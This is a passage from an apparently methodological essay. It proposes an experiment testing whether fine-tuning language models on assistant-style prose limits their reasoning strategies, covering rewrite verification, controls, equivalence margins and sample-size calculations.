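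Most of the 880,000 texts were stories, news articles and research abstracts that Sourati and colleagues used to track changes in style over time. To check whether rewriting changed the meaning, they compared vectors of about 10,400 model-rewritten texts with vectors of the originals. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also rated the similarity of 20 pairs of stories, giving an average of 2.97 out of 3.

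In the other study, three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The models also received an expert's comments on each essay. Some comments addressed the essay's argument, so it was reasonable for the models to change some of the content. Without the comments, grammar edits moved the essays' vectors by only about 0.01 to 0.05, compared with roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for more extensive revisions.

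But one grammar edit shows how a small change can break an argument. A student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku's version said that the drawbacks "do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion, but it kept the student's conclusion and dropped the "perhaps".

The two studies are compatible, because a rewrite can keep the topic and nearly all of the meaning while reversing one inference. A vector for a whole text may barely register the change. Sourati and colleagues' check was adequate for their question about style, but training data for reasoning needs a check of every step. One way to do this would be:

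1. Store each solution as a list of steps, with the inputs, operation, result and reason for each. A program verifies the arithmetic.
2. Have one model write all the versions from this list, so that no register is the original from which the others are copies.
3. Have a different model, which has not seen the list, extract the steps from each version. A program then flags any step that is missing, extra, altered or out of order.
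4. Ask people who don't know the experiment's predictions to check a random sample.
5. Plant some errors, such as a reversed comparison, to measure how many the model and the people miss.

Expressions of doubt, checks and changes of approach count as steps here, because a "wait" can introduce a check. Reasons also count, so a terse version that gave only "9³ = 729" would fail because it omits why there are nine choices for each digit.

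The sample has to be large. Li and Zhou checked 40 rewrites and found major problems in two. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of major problems is therefore 0.6% to 17%, or 60 to 1,700 faulty examples in their training set of 10,000. If people checked 300 versions in each register and found no major problems, the rate in each would probably be below 1%.

If one version of a problem fails, that problem has to be removed from every set. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports uneven losses between two models that restyled their own reasoning. After formatting errors, one had 599 usable examples and the other had 387. If registers lost examples this unevenly, one set might keep hard problems that another had lost. The six main sets need 15 different texts per problem, so if 5% of texts fail, only 46% of problems would survive.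 Giving every failed text the same fixed number of retries would save many of the others.

Researchers also need to confirm that the registers differ as intended. *Style or Content?* (2026) warns that a program trained to recognise styles may rely on differences in topic instead. Its remedy is parallel texts, such as English translations of the Bible, which have the same content in different styles. The proposed sets are already parallel in this way. Counting Biber's features would show whether the assistant version has the dense, noun-heavy grammar of real chat models.

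### Controls

Before any further training, researchers measure how often the base model uses each strategy and how well each one works. Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so they also train another group of copies on solutions in the base model's own wording. The base model writes these solutions without seeing the answers, and the researchers keep correct ones that use the assigned strategies.

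The terse solutions are shorter than the others, so comparing them would mix the effects of style and length. To separate them, another set contains solutions in assistant prose, cut to the length of the terse ones but with every step kept. The full-length assistant and conversational sets have the same average length.

The last control is a style as unfamiliar to the base model as the assistant register but otherwise unlike it, such as the prose of a Victorian schoolbook. It is needed because the results with TESSY suggest that unfamiliar wording alone can lower accuracy. The two styles should match in perplexity (how poorly the base model predicts them on average) and contain similar shares of improbable tokens, which produce the largest updates in fine-tuning. Matching perplexity alone doesn't ensure similar shares, because a text in which every token has a probability of 50% has the same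 perplexity as one in which nine tokens in ten have 90% and the tenth has about 0.25%.

### Testing every model in every register

After training, every model gets new problems from the same families. The main measure is the percentage of attempts that reach the right answer by the held-out strategy when the prompt names it as the method to use, because the cost claim and the default claim predict different results here. The models then take the other tests for suppressed and lost paths.

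In the main test, models can write in any register. In further tests, worked examples prompt every model to write in each of the three registers. Researchers should report how often the models use the requested register and keep the attempts where they don't, since dropping those attempts could bias the sample toward easy problems.

The invented success rates below show why every model has to write in every register. They cover two of the three.

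| What lowers success | Trained and writing in assistant style | Trained in assistant, writing in conversational | Trained in conversational, writing in assistant | Trained and writing in conversational style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in assistant style | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Having trained in assistant style | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Writing in a style without practice | 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% |

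If each model wrote only in its own register, the result would be 50% against 60% in both of the first two cases, even though changing the style fully restores the ability in one and doesn't help at all in the other. In the third case, style would seem to have no effect.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions concern the held-out strategy unless the table says otherwise.

| Explanation | Ordinary prompt | Prompt names the strategy | Unfamiliar style | Several strategies per problem |
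|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claim | Disappears after assistant training | Still missing, even after light retraining | Strategy survives | Does not bring it back |
| Cost claim | Rarer after assistant training | More errors or tokens than after conversational training | Smaller loss than with assistant style | Difference between registers remains |
| Default claim | Rarer after assistant training | Registers equal within the chosen margin | No loss on request | Registers still equal on request |
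| Interference | Accuracy falls for all strategies | Accuracy still lower | About the same loss as with assistant style | Does little to help |
| Lack of strategy variety | Rarer after one-strategy training in every register | Any loss is similar in every register | Same pattern as the other registers | Loss shrinks or disappears |

Register and the number of strategies seen in training can both affect how often a model uses the held-out strategy. Suppose that after training on one strategy, assistant copies use the held-out strategy in 4% of attempts and conversational copies in 10%. After training on several strategies, the figures are 9% and 11%. The gap between registers shrinks from 6 points to 2, so training on several strategies would have removed most of the effect of style. Detecting this requires an experiment that varies both register and the number of strategies.

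### Deciding in advance what counts as no difference

Before training starts, researchers should publish their predictions and name one main comparison. In this experiment, the main comparison is between the assistant and conversational sets with styled working, averaged over one-strategy and several-strategy training, which gives ten copies in each register. The other comparisons are secondary because, with so many, a few would look significant by chance.

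They should also set an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant. Three percentage points is a reasonable choice. To conclude that two models are equivalent, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely between −3 and +3 points. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss a real one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had a margin stated in advance.

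Models with identical accuracy can get different questions right, as 128 of 145 such pairs did in Singh's data. Researchers should therefore compare the models question by question as well as overall. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that this also makes the test more sensitive, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

### How many questions a three-point difference needs

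Miller's formula gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ between two models. With the same number of attempts for both, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + 2σ²/K) / δ²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference in success rates. σ² is the average variance between attempts at the same question, and K is the number of attempts per question in each register.

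Suppose, as in one of Miller's examples, that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each register's rates then have a variance of 1/12 across questions, and σ² is 1/6. If the two registers' rates have a correlation of 0.8, ω² is 2 × 1/12 × (1 − 0.8), or 1/30. Ten copies making two attempts each give K = 20, so

n = 7.85 × (1/30 + 1/60) / 0.03² ≈ 436

With a single attempt per question in each register, n would be about 3,200. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise reports that averaging many answers and pairing the questions can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected. Sampling at temperature zero is not a good substitute for averaging. Miller shows that it can triple the variance between questions, and it would also hide every strategy except the model's most likely one.

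The formula treats each model as fixed, but training the same model again with another seed gives slightly different results. If the overall success rates of copies trained on the same kind of set have a standard deviation s, and each register has R copies, this adds 2s²/R to the variance of the difference. Asking more questions can't reduce it. The requirement becomes

n = (ω² + 2σ²/K) / [(δ/2.80)² − 2s²/R]

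With s = 1.5 points and R = 10, detecting a three-point difference takes about 720 questions. If s were above about 2.4 points, no number of questions would be enough, and the experiment would need more trained copies.

Showing equivalence takes more questions. If the true difference is zero, the constant is 1.64 + 1.28 = 2.93, because the result has to fall inside both ends of the margin. Singh's tables use 0.84 instead of 1.28, which gives about a 60% chance of showing equivalence rather than the stated 80%. Correcting this raises Singh's figure for a three-point margin on the MMLU test from 962 questions to about 1,330.

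The last column below allows for test questions that come in groups of ten from the same template. If the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9.

| Aim | True difference | Independent questions | Ten per template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a difference | 3 points | 720 | 1,360 |
| Show equivalence within 3 points | 0 | 830 | 1,580 |
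| Show equivalence within 3 points | 1 point | 2,540 | 4,820 |

These numbers are somewhat too low because they use constants that apply when s is known, and ten copies per register give only a rough estimate of s. A pilot with a few copies would replace the assumed values with measured ones. It is harder to measure whether several strategies protect against the effect of style. That effect is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is twice that of the main comparison, and detecting an effect of the same size takes about four times as much data.

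Miller analysed a mathematics test that contained the same questions in many languages. Treating the versions of each question as a group raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The same problem posed in three registers is also a group, and should count as one question.

### Checking the measurement itself

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests its method on two samples from the same model, so any difference it finds must be an error. Researchers could run a similar check here by training two groups of copies on the same set and confirming that the analysis finds no difference between them. They could also train a group on solutions with some steps removed, which should lower success, and confirm that the analysis detects the loss.

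People should check the marking software by marking a sample in each register by hand. In one of Singh's experiments, changing only the rule for finding the answer in a model's output raised its measured GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%. Software that finds answers easily in neat assistant prose but misses them in casual text could create a difference between registers much larger than three points.

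### A cheaper version

The full design trains 75 copies, 60 on the main sets and 15 on the controls. Before training them, researchers could use published checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training) to check whether there is a loss to explain. For example, they could ask the base and fine-tuned versions of Olmo 3 for the same strategies by name. If the fine-tuned model carries them out as well as the base model does, that is evidence against the claim that training into one style limits reasoning, for those strategies. If it does worse, the comparison can't identify the cause, because Olmo's training changed style and content together.

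A small training experiment could come next, using models such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, which Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned. It would need only 25 copies of each model if it left out the terse register, the versions with styled answers, and every control except the one that uses the model's own wording. Showing equivalence within 5 points instead of 3 would take about 200 independent questions. Models this small may know few strategies, so the problems would have to be simple. A difference of less than 5 points could also still matter in practice.

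### Questions the design leaves open

Some effects may appear only in larger models. In *StyleBench*, for example, exploring several approaches helped only large models. If a small model can't explore in any register, training it into one style can't take that ability away. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show how the effects change with size, but not whether the trend continues beyond the largest model tested.

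Twelve thousand examples are also few compared with the 2.2 million in Olmo 3's Instruct training, and a small loss in reasoning ability might become a large one with more examples. The design also covers only supervised fine-tuning, although preference training shapes the assistant's style too. Researchers could add conditions with more examples and with preference training, but a preference for one style is hard to separate from a preference for the reasoning in it.

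The choice of base model matters because recent ones were probably trained on a lot of chatbot output. If that training has already had an effect, all the copies share it, so comparing them can't reveal it. A model trained only on text from before chatbots would avoid the problem but might reason too poorly to be useful.

Researchers already know the held-out strategies, so the experiment can't show whether a style prevents a model from finding an approach that nobody has thought of. It also can't show whether a style prevents a model from making a good judgement on a question with no checkable answer.

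Because the design holds the reasoning steps constant, it also excludes part of what people may mean by assistant style. If chat models explain every step, avoid tentative guesses or settle on an answer early, those habits change the reasoning as well as the prose. Equivalent results across styles would indicate that the wording doesn't limit reasoning, but ordinary assistant training could still narrow it through the steps in its examples.
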